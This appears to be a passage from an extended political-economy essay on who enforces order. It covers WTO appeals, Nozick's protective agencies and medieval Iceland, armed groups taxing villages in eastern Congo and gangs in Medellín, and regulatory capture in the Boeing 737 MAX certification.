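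This partly supports Keohane. The WTO's rules and habits have outlasted American support, and a group of large traders has kept an appeal system running at little expense, as Snidal's argument would suggest. But the group has replaced only the judging and cannot make the United States accept a ruling. A limit on tariffs that does not bind the largest importer gives all other countries a reason to ask for exceptions. Sumana and Van den Bossche (2025), in *The MPIA and the Future of WTO Dispute Settlement*, expect the Appellate Body to stay closed for years and hope that the substitute will eventually cover all members. WTO members are also discussing whether to make panel reports final, which would remove the right of appeal, so a losing member could no longer block a report by appealing to the closed Appellate Body. The WTO's General Council met in October 2026 without making any decision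 on reform, according to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*.

### Does enforcement wear out the enforcer?

The United States disabled the Appellate Body because it disliked the rulings. The seven judges and their staff cost the United States almost nothing, so Gilpin's prediction does not explain the closure. A hegemon can stop enforcing a rule long before it runs out of money.

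Military spending is a better test, since it includes most of what the United States pays to restrain other states. It took roughly 9 percent of American output at its height in the 1960s and between 3 and 4 percent in the early 2020s. Gilpin expected this share to grow, but it shrank. Britain's record also counts against his view, because the patrols, courts and diplomacy it used against the slave trade cost far too little to have weakened the country.

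Some countries that spent little on defence, such as West Germany and Japan, grew faster than the United States during the Cold War. But they were also rebuilding after World War II and adopting existing technology, which makes fast growth easier. South Korea and Taiwan grew faster still while paying for large armies.

Individual wars can do more damage than the average burden suggests. Spending on the Vietnam War added to the inflation and the loss of confidence in the dollar that led the United States to stop exchanging dollars for gold in 1971. That decision ended the monetary system the country had set up after the Second World War. This episode fits Gilpin's account better than the long-run figures do, although it did not end American dominance.

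A hegemon that enforces order can also lose its lead, because order helps its rivals. In the earlier example, the state with 40 percent of the benefit pays the whole cost of 100 and gains 20 a year, while the others gain 180. If it starts with 40 percent of the world's income, its share falls, because it receives only a tenth of the net gains. If it made the others pay, it would gain 120 and they would gain 80, and its share would rise. A benevolent hegemon can thus decline relative to the others even though enforcement leaves it richer than it would be without it. The growth of Japan and later China in markets that the United States helped to keep open is consistent with this, though both countries also grew because of what they did at home, and nobody knows how fast they would have grown in a more closed world.

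## Rival protection agencies: Nozick's argument and medieval Iceland

The United States became an enforcer when it was already far stronger than other states. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick argued that a dominant enforcer would emerge from a market in which people bought protection from competing firms, and that this could happen without violating anyone's rights. People could end up under something like Hobbes's sovereign without agreeing to appoint one. Anarcho-capitalists, who want private firms to replace the state, reply that the firms would keep competing. They often point to medieval Iceland, which had laws and courts for more than three centuries but no government to enforce them.

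### From hired guards to a minimal state

Nozick starts from Locke's state of nature, in which everyone may defend himself, punish wrongdoers and demand compensation. Neighbours first band together for defence, but everyone is always on call, and a quarrelsome member can draw the rest into his disputes. Some people therefore set up agencies that sell protection to others.

Nozick considers what happens when clients of two agencies quarrel and the agencies disagree about who is right. If the agencies fight and one keeps winning, the loser's clients switch to the winner. If each wins near its own base, people move or switch until the agencies have separate territories. If they are evenly matched, they agree to obey a common court to avoid constant fighting. In every case, nearly everyone in an area ends up under one system for settling disputes, which Nozick calls the dominant protective agency.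 Most markets don't work this way because a second-best product is still useful, whereas a second-best agency fails its clients whenever they face clients of the best one.

Some people will refuse to join the dominant agency and enforce their own rights. They may punish the wrong person or punish too harshly. Nozick argues that anyone may resist a procedure he knows to be unreliable or unfair, and may ask his agency to do it for him. The independents have the same right, but only the dominant agency is strong enough to impose its judgement on everyone else. It therefore has a monopoly in practice without claiming any special right.

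An independent who may not use force against the agency's clients cannot protect himself from them. Nozick holds that people who forbid a merely risky activity must compensate those the ban disadvantages. The agency can do this most cheaply by protecting the independents in disputes with its clients. If protection costs 100 a year and an independent would have spent 60 protecting himself, the agency may charge him 60 and must pay the other 40. Everyone in the territory now has protection, and the agency has become a minimal state.

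The argument mixes economic and moral claims:

| Step | Kind of claim |
|---|---|
| People hire specialised agencies | Economic |
| One agency or federation comes to dominate each territory | Economic |
| It may forbid risky private justice against its clients | Moral |
| Only the dominant agency can make such a ban effective | Economic |
| It owes compensation to the people it disarms | Moral |
| Protection is the cheapest way to compensate them | Economic |
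| It pays what it owes | A prediction that it will act morally |

The last step has the least support. The agency's paying clients would have to cover the 40, and an agency without rivals loses little by refusing to pay. The moral right to forbid risky procedures is also very broad. It lets an agency ban any procedure it distrusts, which could include a rival agency's courts as well as private revenge.

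### When fighting costs too much

David Friedman, an economist and anarcho-capitalist, rejected the prediction that one agency would become dominant. In *The Machinery of Freedom* (1973), he argued that protection agencies, as businesses, would avoid war. Guards would want high pay for risking their lives, so an agency that fought would have to charge more and would lose clients to peaceful competitors. Agencies would therefore agree in advance on which court should settle their disputes. He conceded that if the United States had only two or three agencies, they might conspire against their customers. If there were 10,000 agencies, the customers of any that conspired could hire another.

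Nozick also expected evenly matched agencies to arbitrate, but he saw a common court as the beginning of a single system. In Friedman's version, each pair of agencies can choose a different court, and no court has authority over the others.

Cowen and Sutter (2005), in *Conflict, Cooperation and Competition in Anarchy*, analyse a confrontation between two agencies, Able and Baker. Suppose a dispute is worth 100 to the agency that prevails, a fight costs each of them 80, and each has an even chance of winning. If both back down, they split the 100. In the table, Able's average payoff comes first:

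| | Baker stands firm | Baker backs down |
|---|---|---|
| Able stands firm | −30, −30 | 100, 0 |
| Able backs down | 0, 100 | 50, 50 |

Each agency wants to stand firm while the other backs down, but a fight is the worst outcome for both. An arbitrator can prevent it by examining the evidence and telling one side to give way. The loser gets nothing, but it would lose 30 on average by fighting, so it obeys. Over many disputes, each agency gains an average of 50 per dispute, less the arbitrator's fee.

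This works because a fight costs each side more than half of what is at stake. If a fight cost only 30, an agency that lost a ruling would gain 20 on average by fighting, and only the fear of losing future business would restrain it. Cowen and Sutter therefore expect anarcho-capitalism to be quite violent if fighting always costs little.

Arbitration also requires the agencies to be roughly equal in strength. If Able wins nine fights in ten, a fight at the original cost of 80 is worth 10 to Able and −70 to Baker. Able can then ignore every ruling against it, and Baker has to back down. Cowen and Sutter expect customers to move to agencies that can win battles, which is how Nozick's dominant agency arises.

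### Can agencies cooperate without forming a cartel?

Cowen (1992), in *Law as a Public Good*, raised an objection that applies even if arbitration works perfectly. A protection agency needs its competitors' cooperation because, as Cowen points out in *Rejoinder to David Friedman on the Economics of Anarchy*, customers would care if other agencies ignored its decisions. Shoppers, by contrast, don't care whether a supermarket is in a price war with its neighbour.

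Cartels usually break down because members cut prices or new firms enter the market. A network of protection agencies could expel the price-cutters and refuse to deal with the newcomers, leaving both unable to promise their customers a peaceful settlement of disputes with the network's customers. The agencies are also armed, so they could then divide the country into territories and tax the inhabitants, much as stationary bandits do.

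Friedman thought that agencies which refused arbitration would lose customers. Cowen doubted it, because an agency that promised never to hand over its guilty clients might attract many customers. The other agencies would have to refuse to deal with it or attack it, and they could do the same to an agency that cut its prices. He also did not think that a large number of agencies would be a safeguard. He wrote that there are already many police forces and local governments, and that the number of independent courts of last resort matters instead.

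*Not from Concentrate* (Barry, Hatfield and colleagues, 2023) supports him on that point. It finds that in ordinary industries where rivals must collaborate, having more and smaller firms does not prevent collusion.

In *Outline of a Critique of Tyler Cowen's "Law as a Public Good"* (1993), the economist Bryan Caplan replied that agencies have a much stronger motive to shun violent rivals than those that cut prices. He notes that dealing with an outlaw agency can get your employees killed, so nobody has to force you to avoid it. An agency that boycotts a price-cutter gives up profitable business for the benefit of the whole industry, and would rather leave that to others. Caplan and Stringham make this the central distinction in *Networks, Law, and the Paradox of Cooperation* (2003), arguing that dispute settlement enforces itself but a price-fixing cartel needs an enforcer, as a ban on doping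 does.

Caplan also expected a network of protection agencies to be weak. Most crime is local, so twenty agencies in Los Angeles would have little business with agencies in Boston. An expelled agency could still patrol streets and guard buildings. Credit-card companies need a central computer to process millions of nearly identical payments, but criminal cases differ so much that a central court might save little. Members can also leave a network. New England banks that resented the rules of a clearing system run by Boston's Suffolk Bank founded a competitor, and many other banks joined it when it opened in 1858.

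Cowen and Sutter accept that fixing prices takes more organisation than settling disputes. But even an honest arbitration network needs rules about who belongs, who judges and whom to expel, and its members can use those rules against a newcomer. If the members always stand firm, the newcomer in the example gets 0 by backing down and −30 by fighting, so it backs down and its customers never win a case. Members need not sacrifice much to stand firm, since Able gains 100 each time the newcomer backs down and may lose customers if Able does so instead. This is a strong answer to Caplan and Stringham, because an agreement to shut out newcomers can be self-enforcing even if a price-fixing agreement cannot.

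The National Collegiate Athletic Association, which governs American college sport, developed in this way. Colleges founded it in the early 1900s to limit violence in football. In 1952 it adopted punishments for members that paid their players. For decades it limited athletes' compensation to tuition, room and board while the largest programmes earned millions, and no rival association stopped this.

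Federal courts applying antitrust law have since undone much of that restriction. Hanson (2000) proposes a similar remedy in *Law as a Regulated Private Good*, which would allow private law only under antitrust regulation. But an enforcer strong enough to impose that regulation on armed agencies would look very much like a state.

Larger agencies have an advantage in settling disputes peacefully too. Suppose settling a dispute between two of its own clients costs an agency 5, settling one with an outsider costs 20, and people quarrel at random. An agency with a tenth of the population as clients spends 18.50 on the average dispute, compared with 11 for one with six-tenths. The small agency will probably lose customers even if nobody fights. A shared court that cut the cost of settling with outsiders to 5 would remove the disadvantage, but it would make the small agency dependent on whoever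 controls the court. Friedman's market is therefore most likely to last where fighting is expensive, size brings little advantage and newcomers can get a fair hearing.

### Chieftains for sale

Norse settlers began arriving in Iceland around 870 and set up a general assembly, the Althing, in 930. The country had no king, and its only public official, the Lawspeaker, had no executive power. About forty chieftains made the laws and appointed the judges, and each held these rights as private property, which he could sell, give away or leave to his heirs.

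A free farmer chose a chieftain by publicly declaring his choice before witnesses, and could leave him the same way at a set time. Gogłoza (2018), in *Anarchist Visions of the Medieval Icelandic Non-State Socio-Political Order*, adds that from about 965 a farmer normally had to choose within his own quarter of the country. Chieftains needed followers to have influence in court, so they competed for them by offering feasts, gifts and, above all, effective help in disputes. Some who lost their followers had to sell their chieftaincies. Farmers therefore selected chieftains for their ability to win cases, and those chieftains were not necessarily fair.

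Mediators and arbitrators settled most quarrels. If a case went to court, the winner had to enforce the judgment himself or find someone who would. Even killing was a civil offence, for which the killer paid compensation to the victim's family. A court could outlaw a man who refused to pay, and anyone could then kill him without owing compensation.

In his 1979 study of Iceland, Friedman emphasised that a victim could transfer his claim to someone stronger. Suppose a claim is worth 100, and a poor farmer has a 10 percent chance of collecting it while a chieftain has an 80 percent chance. Any price between 10 and 80 leaves both better off, and the offender can no longer rely on his victim's weakness to ignore the claim. But a farmer with only one powerful chieftain nearby would get a price close to 10. In *Eyrbyggja Saga*, Thorolf gives the chieftain Snorri a valuable wood to pursue his claim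 over dead slaves. The sagas were written long after the events they describe, but their audience evidently found such bargains believable.

Most Icelanders had no choice of chieftain. In the early twelfth century, 4,560 farmers had full political rights in a population of about 60,000. The head of each household chose the chieftain for everyone in it. Able-bodied people without a fixed home risked outlawry, and slaves had no political rights. Tenants could legally choose their chieftain, but a tenant whose landlord was a chieftain had good reason to follow him. Of the historians Gogłoza cites, Orri Vésteinsson counts 2,500 leased farms in the twelfth century and considers the tenants only technically free, while Jón Viðar Sigurðsson puts tenants at no more than a quarter of farmers and thinks they were fairly independent.

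Gogłoza concludes that the anarcho-capitalist picture of Iceland is an anachronism. This is persuasive as a judgement on Icelandic society, but it matters less for Nozick's argument, because several thousand heads of households choosing among dozens of chieftains is still a competitive market, even if most of the people it affected had no say.

### How a few families took over

During the twelfth century, some families began to accumulate chieftaincies by purchase, inheritance and marriage. By the 1220s about half a dozen families controlled most of the country, and they spent the next forty years fighting each other. More than 2,000 men fought in the largest battle in Icelandic history, at Örlygsstaðir in 1238. The Norwegian king, Haakon IV, made several chieftains his retainers and acquired chieftaincies himself. Between 1262 and 1264 the Icelanders accepted him as their ruler, region by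 region, and agreed to pay him a tax.

One explanation for the collapse is the tithe, a church tax that Iceland adopted around 1097. A quarter of it went to poor farmers, and the rest supported the bishops, priests and church buildings. Most churches stood on private farms, and owners who also employed the priest could control half of the revenue. Farmers still had to pay the tithe if they left their chieftain, so chieftains who owned churches had an income that did not depend on keeping their followers content. A weakness of this explanation is that more than a century passed between the tithe law and the civil wars. The money could have accumulated slowly, but many church owners who were not chieftains also received it.

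The growth of inherited territories explains more directly why competition stopped. Once a family owned all the chieftaincies in a district, a farmer there could in theory still declare for a chieftain elsewhere, but one several days' ride away could not protect him from his neighbours. This is close to Nozick's case of agencies that each win battles near their own base. The market in chieftaincies, which Friedman admired, also let a rich family buy out its competitors. This account doesn't yet explain why concentration took so long, though tithe income may be part of the answer.

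Norwegian interference came too late to explain the concentration of power, which had begun before Haakon was born in 1204, but it helps explain how the system ended. Haakon was an outside ally for chieftains against their enemies, with resources that none of them could match. Without him, the wars might have ended with one Icelandic family in control or with several separate lordships. Nobody can tell whether either outcome would have restored the farmers' choice of chieftain.

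The cost of fighting probably changed as well. An early chieftain relied on farmers who had work to do at home and could leave him if he asked too much. A thirteenth-century lord could call out a whole district, and he was fighting for control of a region. In the Able and Baker example, if the stake doubles to 200 and a fight still costs 80, each side gains 20 on average by fighting, so the loser of a ruling has no immediate reason to accept it.

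Iceland's history supports Nozick's prediction that protectors come to dominate territories. It gives much less support to his moral argument, because the great families seized power from their rivals and there is little sign that they compensated anyone.

### Was three centuries long enough?

Defenders of the Icelandic system reply that it lasted 332 years, longer than the United States has existed. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks a society without a government must collapse at once. But the figure includes the civil wars and the decades before them, when many farmers no longer had any real choice of chieftain. Competition probably lasted about 250 years. Several hundred miles of ocean also protected Iceland, so for most of that time its chieftains did not have to raise an army against a foreign state.

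Friedman also argued that the final decades were less bloody than their reputation suggests. He estimated from deaths recorded in the sagas that the civil wars killed about the same share of the population each year as murder did in the United States in the 1970s. But the sagas are mostly about prominent men and their feuds, and may leave out many victims of lower status.

Geloso and Leeson, in *Are Anarcho-Capitalists Insane?*, compared living standards in Iceland with those in parts of medieval Europe that had governments. They found that Icelanders were about as tall as, or taller than, other northern Europeans except the Swedes. But their Icelandic sample for the twelfth to sixteenth centuries has only six skeletons, and most of that period came after the submission to Norway.

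Geloso and Leeson also estimated that an Icelandic man earned about 48 grams of silver a year in the thirteenth century, compared with 311 grams for an Englishman. Silver bought more in Iceland, and after adjusting for prices they conclude that living standards there were probably no lower. Their price comparison covers beef, wool, butter, cheese, suet and dried fish, all of which Iceland produced itself. It leaves out grain, which Icelanders had to import and the English ate every day, so it probably makes Iceland look richer than it was.

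## Armed groups in eastern Congo and gangs in Medellín

Nozick's dominant agency grows because clients choose to pay it. In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993), the economist Mancur Olson described an enforcer nobody hires. He settles among people he could rob, because taxing and protecting them brings him more than robbing them once. Researchers have tested parts of this theory in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo, where armed groups tax villages outside the government's control. They have also studied a related case in Medellín, Colombia, where street gangs settle disputes in areas the police can reach.

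### Bandits who stay

Roving bandits take whatever they can carry and move on. They would all gain if each band left the villagers enough to plant the next harvest, but the next band will take whatever one leaves. Villagers who expect to lose everything produce little. The bandits face the same dilemma as the two runners. A bandit strong enough to keep the others out, whom Olson calls a stationary bandit, escapes it. He takes a regular share as tax and protects the rest, because next year's tax depends on it.

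Suppose a village would produce 100 a year untaxed, and output falls by 1 for every percentage point of tax. At a tax of 50 percent, the village produces 50 and the bandit collects 25, the most he can get. The villagers keep the other 25. He will also pay for guards as long as each extra 1 he spends adds at least 2 to output, since he collects half of the increase.

This restraint depends on how long he expects to stay. A bandit who thinks a rival will drive him out next month does better by taking everything now. His restraint also depends on whether he cares about the villagers. If he values each unit they keep a quarter as much as a unit he takes, his best tax is one third. He then collects 22 and they keep 44.

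The sociologist Charles Tilly argued in *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime* (1985) that European states grew out of protection rackets that defeated their rivals. Rulers fought rivals at home and abroad, protected their supporters and taxed people to pay for it. Their own wars caused much of the danger they offered protection from. Most of the political units that competed for power in Europe in 1500 disappeared over the next few centuries as others conquered or absorbed them. Treating subjects well helped a state survive this competition only where it helped to raise taxes or armies.

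### Where armed groups settle

In *On the Origins of the State* (2020), Sánchez de la Sierra studied when armed groups in eastern Congo become stationary bandits. Places without a working government have few statistics, so his team of ten surveyors compiled year-by-year histories, going back to 1995, of 239 villages and the 411 mines attached to them. They spent a week in each village, interviewed six to eight households in private and trained local historians to compile a separate account, which the team compared with its own. The histories still rely on memories up to twenty years old.

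He compared how the groups responded to two rises in mineral prices. In 2000, Sony announced that its PlayStation 2, which used coltan, would go on sale for Christmas. Manufacturers rushed to buy the mineral, pushing its price from $90 to $590 a kilogram before the price collapsed at the end of the year. Gold rose sharply after 2006 as investors looked for a safe asset. Neither rise started in eastern Congo, so the groups' conduct is unlikely to have caused either.

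Porters carry coltan from the mines in bags of up to 75 kilograms, so an armed group can block the path and take a share of every load. A miner produces at most ten grams of gold a day, and miners hide it, sometimes by swallowing it. A group can't easily tax the gold, but it can tax the villages, on average ten hours' walk from the mines, where miners' families spend their earnings.

In the 2018 manuscript of the study, Sánchez de la Sierra estimates how a 2.7-fold rise in each mineral's American price (one unit on a logarithmic scale) changed the groups' behaviour in places with that mineral. The figures are changes in probability, in percentage points, and those in brackets are not statistically significant at the 5 percent level:

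| | Coltan: mine | Coltan: village | Gold: mine | Gold: village |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armed group settles | 7 | (4) | (5) | 12 |
| Armed group provides security | 6 | (2) | (5) | 15 |
| Armed group taxes mineral output | 6 | – | (−4) | – |
| Armed group charges miners for entry | (1) | – | (4) | – |

Coltan had its effect mainly at mines near airstrips, from which traders flew the mineral out. When the price of gold rose, armed groups also taxed village food markets more often and set up more tax administrations. They dismantled tax administrations and courts in the coltan miners' villages when the price of coltan rose, probably because the groups' men could earn more at the mines.

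Some groups govern in detail. In 2017 the Nduma Defence of Congo–Rénové taxed 38,480 adults in 108 villages. It took censuses, issued tokens to people who had paid the poll tax, punished theft and sexual offences, and set its 10 percent tax on business turnover to compete with the government's rate. It had 2,377 fighters and administrators, or about one for every sixteen adults it taxed.

### Do villagers gain when a group settles?

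To measure villagers' welfare, Sánchez de la Sierra combined cattle purchases, weddings (which are expensive) and the number of people moving into a village into one index. The index was 0.24 standard deviations higher when a militia from the region controlled a village than when no group did. It was 0.32 higher under units of the Congolese army, which also taxed villages illegally for their own profit. It showed no clear change under external groups, which were mostly foreign or of other ethnicities.

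This roughly fits the example of a bandit who cares about the villagers, but other evidence in the study fits less well. Households considered village militias, which their own neighbours had formed, legitimate in 75 percent of cases, compared with 20 percent for larger regional militias. Yet the gains came from the regional militias, and village militias had no significant effect, perhaps because they were too weak to protect anyone.

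Armed groups may also choose villages that are already getting richer, so Sánchez de la Sierra made a second estimate using the Sun City peace agreement of 2003, after which many groups withdrew at about the same time. In that estimate, having a militia raised the index by 0.71 standard deviations. Most of that increase reflects people moving in, since the effects on cattle and weddings were not statistically significant. More people also moved into villages under external groups, so migration is doubtful evidence of good rule. Villages without a settled group may also have recovered more when the war ended, which would make the militias' departure look more harmful than it was.

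### When rebels can no longer collect taxes

If collecting taxes restrains a bandit, losing them should make him more dangerous. *Monopoly of Taxation Without a Monopoly of Violence* (Henn, Mugaruka and colleagues, 2024) examines an army operation that stopped the FDLR, a Rwandan rebel group, from collecting taxes. By 2009 the FDLR controlled most of Basile, a remote district of South Kivu, where it ran courts and collected about $65 a year from each household. Attacks by armed groups were half as common in the villages it controlled as elsewhere, although it pillaged villages it did not control.

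That year the Congolese army and United Nations troops launched an operation called Kimia II. They greatly outnumbered the FDLR, which left its villages without a fight. By 2011 the FDLR had lost 90 percent of the villages it had held in Basile. But its fighters moved into the nearby forest, and the army did not have enough soldiers in the villages to keep them out.

Each year before Kimia II, the FDLR attacked about 7 percent of the villages it controlled. The operation raised that figure by 24 percentage points, and the effect lasted four to five years. About nine-tenths of the increase was pillage. The attackers usually came at night, used informants and chose richer households. They did not single out officials or other likely targets of revenge, and they avoided villages where the army was present.

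Olson's theory explains the change well. An average pillage yielded goods worth $5,465, while taxing a village brought in $17,902 a year, so 3.7 months of taxes were worth as much as one pillage. Once the army had ended the FDLR's tax collection, the group had no future income from these villages to lose by pillaging them.

Army officers began collecting their own illegal taxes, about $10,600 a year from each village. Even including what the FDLR stole, the average household lost $24 less a year to armed men than before. But the chance that a village would suffer a rape in a given year rose by 12 percentage points, plunder by 20 and kidnapping by 23. The attackers often kidnapped people to carry the loot. Few villagers would have accepted this much more violence to save $24 a year. The army had taken over tax collection from the FDLR without taking over its role of protecting villages, and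 the attacks faded only as the army gained firmer control of the area.

The Sun City agreement removed rebels by offering them places in the army. In the villages held by groups that signed it, the government's share of control rose from under 10 percent to 40 percent within three years. The share of these villages that suffered violence fell from 30 percent to below 10 percent.

The problems came later, as new armed groups multiplied and some demanded government posts for their own people. Former rebels kept separate chains of command inside the army, and one of their leaders, Laurent Nkunda, built a parallel force of about 10,000 troops. Many people in the east came to see part of the army as Rwandan. Henn and colleagues conclude that buying off rebels encourages others to take up arms. The timing supports this, but new groups could also have formed in those years for other reasons. The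 two policies also targeted different groups at different times, so the comparison can't show that a deal with the FDLR would have worked equally well.

### Gangs close to the police

Medellín has a well-funded city government and about as many police officers per person as Los Angeles. Yet more than 350 gangs, known as combos, operate in nearly all its low- and middle-income neighbourhoods. For *Gang rule* (2024), Blattman, Duncan and colleagues interviewed 140 members of gangs and of the larger criminal organisations that supply them. A typical combo has 15 to 40 paid members and a monopoly on drug sales across a few blocks. Many combos also stop fights, punish thieves and collect debts. Residents who buy this protection typically pay about $1 a week, and businesses about $2.

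To measure gang rule, Blattman and colleagues surveyed nearly 7,000 residents and businesses in 2019. They asked how often the combo and the state responded to 17 kinds of problem, such as muggings, noise and unpaid debts, and scored the answers from 0 for never to 1 for always. The state averaged 0.41 and the combos 0.34. The combo scored higher than the state in 31 percent of neighbourhoods, and residents generally found the combo faster and easier to contact.

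The usual explanation is that gangs fill gaps left by the state, which implies that more policing and better services would push them out. A boundary change in 1987 made it possible to test this. The city council divided six districts into sixteen, each with its own police and offices for settling disputes, so some blocks had to rely on more distant offices than their neighbours across the new border. Over the following decades the city nearly tripled its police per person and spent far more on security, and blocks closer to an office were closer to these added resources. Blattman and colleagues compared pairs of nearby blocks, all within 300 metres of a new border.

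Residents of blocks 400 metres closer to state offices rated the state 12 percent more accessible and also reported 23 percent more gang rule. The increase seems to have occurred mainly near profitable drug markets, and gangs in less profitable areas did not respond. Gang leaders said that keeping a neighbourhood quiet gives the police less reason to come in, seize drugs and make arrests.

Their model shows when this motive wins. Let γ be how much an extra unit of state services lowers the price residents will pay the gang for protection, and π the gang's possible profit from drugs. Let λ be how much an extra unit of state services increases the share of that profit the gang can save by governing a little more. With diminishing returns to governing, the gang responds to more state services by governing more if

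λ × π > γ.

If γ is 0.5 and λ is 0.01, that happens when drug profits exceed 50. Where the state is already dominant, λ may be negative because the gang's efforts achieve little. This could explain why gangs rarely govern rich neighbourhoods, even though drug sales there could be profitable.

The survey doesn't support gang leaders' other claim, that governing made residents loyal. In areas with profitable drug markets, being closer to the state lowered residents' opinion of both the gang and the state. Nobody recorded where gangs operated before 1987, so Blattman and colleagues could not check whether the new borders followed gang territories. However, they found that blocks on either side were similar in most other respects, and gangs seem to have begun governing only in the early 2000s.

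*State-Building in the City* (Blattman, Duncan and colleagues, 2026) reports a more direct test, a 20-month programme that sent many more city staff, but no extra police, to 40 neighbourhoods. On average, the paper found negligible effects on security and on residents' opinion of the state, and an early draft of *Gang rule* reported no decrease in gang rule. Results were null or negative where the state had started out weaker. According to *Civilian alternatives to policing* (2022), an earlier paper on the experiment, city agencies worked only sporadically in those places. Where the state had started out stronger, the agencies delivered what they had promised, and crime fell.

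### When competition among enforcers helps

In eastern Congo, armed groups compete mainly by fighting over places to tax. The share of coltan areas that suffered an attack rose by 65 percentage points in 2000, compared with 25 points in gold areas. The strongest groups took the most profitable sites, whether or not they treated villagers well. A group that fears losing a village has less reason to protect it. This competition harms villagers, who may do better under one secure group than under several insecure ones.

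In Medellín, neither the gangs nor the state can easily remove the other, and a gang that lets disorder spread attracts police. Competition with the state therefore gives gangs a reason to settle disputes and stop thefts. Many residents value having both the state and the local gang, or combo, and only 46 percent agreed that their neighbourhood would be better off without the combo. But they can't hire a different combo or vote out its leader, and about half expected threats or violence if they refused to pay. So more gang rule isn't clearly a gain for them, and the study did not measure whether they were safer or richer overall.

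The gangs' restraint also depends on having drug profits to protect. Blattman and colleagues point to El Salvador, where gangs have almost no retail drug trade and provide little or no order. If Medellín's government destroyed the drug market without taking over the gangs' policing, it could repeat the army's mistake in Basile.

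## The aviation regulator and the Boeing 737 MAX

Medellín's gangs compete with the state to keep order. A manufacturer can't replace its safety regulator in that way, but it may be able to steer the regulator's decisions. Many people think Boeing did this to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which approved the 737 MAX airliner in March 2017. Two of the aircraft had crashed by March 2019, killing 346 people. If the FAA was captured, it needs a different remedy than if it was short of engineers or had been lied to.

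### Why an industry might get the regulator it wants

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), Stigler argued that industries usually get the regulation they want and that it mainly benefits them. Suppose a weaker safety rule saves one manufacturer $50 million and costs 100 million passengers $1 each. Together the passengers lose twice what the manufacturer gains, but the manufacturer would spend up to $50 million to get the rule, while no passenger would spend more than $1 to stop it. One of Stigler's examples was the board that controlled American airline routes, which had not admitted a new major airline since 1938.

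Sam Peltzman's *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976) explains why industries don't get everything they want. A politician has to balance the industry's support against votes. Peltzman wrote about prices, but the reasoning also applies to safety. Suppose relaxing a rule by x steps gains a politician 12x in industry support and loses him x² in votes, because each step angers people more than the last. He does best by stopping at six steps. If a crash doubles the public's anger, he loses 2x² instead and does best by stopping at three. Regulation should therefore tighten after a disaster and loosen again as people forget it.

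In *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991), Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole described how an agency can help a firm by hiding information from the legislators who rely on it for facts about the firm. This resembles the collusion between supervisor and worker in Tirole's model, and the remedies are similar.

These theories give reasons to expect capture, but a decision that pleases an industry doesn't prove it. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), ask anyone who alleges capture to show three things:

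1. what the public interest requires, stated clearly enough for others to dispute;
2. that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest;
3. that the industry intended this shift and did enough to have plausibly caused it.

They also distinguish strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than it would be without the regulation, from weak capture, which only reduces the regulation's benefit.

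### The race with Airbus

Aircraft makers are in a similar position to the two runners. Each can win orders by saving time on safety work, but passengers are worse off if all of them do it. In December 2010 Boeing's main rival, Airbus, launched the A320neo, promising that its new engines would use up to 15 percent less fuel. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes how Boeing responded. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report after an 18-month investigation.

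At first the head of Boeing's airliner business saw no good case for putting new engines on the 737, a design from the 1960s. But in the spring of 2011 American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for more than a decade, warned that it was about to order hundreds of Airbus aircraft. Boeing then chose new engines over a new aircraft. One analyst estimated the cost at about $3 billion, compared with $10 billion for a new design.

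Boeing also wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to fly the MAX without simulator training, which is expensive for airlines. It promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required such training. Southwest had ordered 200 aircraft and had an option on 191 more, so the requirement would have cost Boeing at least $200 million on that contract alone, or at least $391 million if Southwest bought them all.

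The larger engines made the MAX less stable in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal part of the tail. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and he judged the result catastrophic. The FAA assumed in its guidance that pilots would respond within four seconds. The House committee found no evidence that Boeing told the FAA about this test, though the rules did not require it to.

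In June 2013 Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system. According to the minutes of their meeting, presenting it as new might lead to "a greater certification and training impact". In March 2016 Boeing's managers approved a change that made MCAS more powerful at low speeds. Hours later, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know that MCAS had become more powerful.

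Boeing's own staff did much of the checking. The FAA lets selected employees of a manufacturer, known as authorized representatives, approve work on the agency's behalf, though the manufacturer pays and supervises them. In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the MAX to Boeing. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. An international panel of regulators later counted 24 engineers in the FAA's Boeing office, only six of them senior, overseeing about 1,500 of these representatives.

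On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor reading set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. The pilots counteracted the software more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the sea, killing all 189 people on board. In December the FAA estimated that the MAX fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the problem, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. On 10 March 2019 the same failure brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight with 157 people on board. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had already done so.

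### Was it capture?

The public interest is that one broken sensor should not be able to crash an airliner, and that pilots should know about software that can move the tail. Passengers also benefit from cheaper flights and lower fuel use, so a regulator could reasonably care about delays and training costs. But those savings were small compared with the harm, and in January 2020 Boeing itself recommended simulator training for the MAX.

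The second and third parts of the test have different answers for different decisions:

| FAA decision | What the FAA knew | What Boeing did |
|---|---|---|
| Let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manual | It did not know that MCAS had become more powerful | Asked for the removal without disclosing the change |
| Exempted the MAX from having a modern crew-alerting system | It knew the system was missing | Argued that installing it was impractical and too expensive |
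| Overruled its own specialists on protecting the rudder cable | It knew their objections | Opposed the specialists' position |
| Let the MAX fly after the first crash | It had its own estimate of future crashes | Promised a software fix |

The first decision fits better under evasion than capture, because Boeing avoided scrutiny by withholding facts. A strict and independent official with the same information could have made the same decision. Carpenter and Moss's test, read literally, might still count it as capture, since the decision moved away from the public interest and Boeing's conduct helped cause it.

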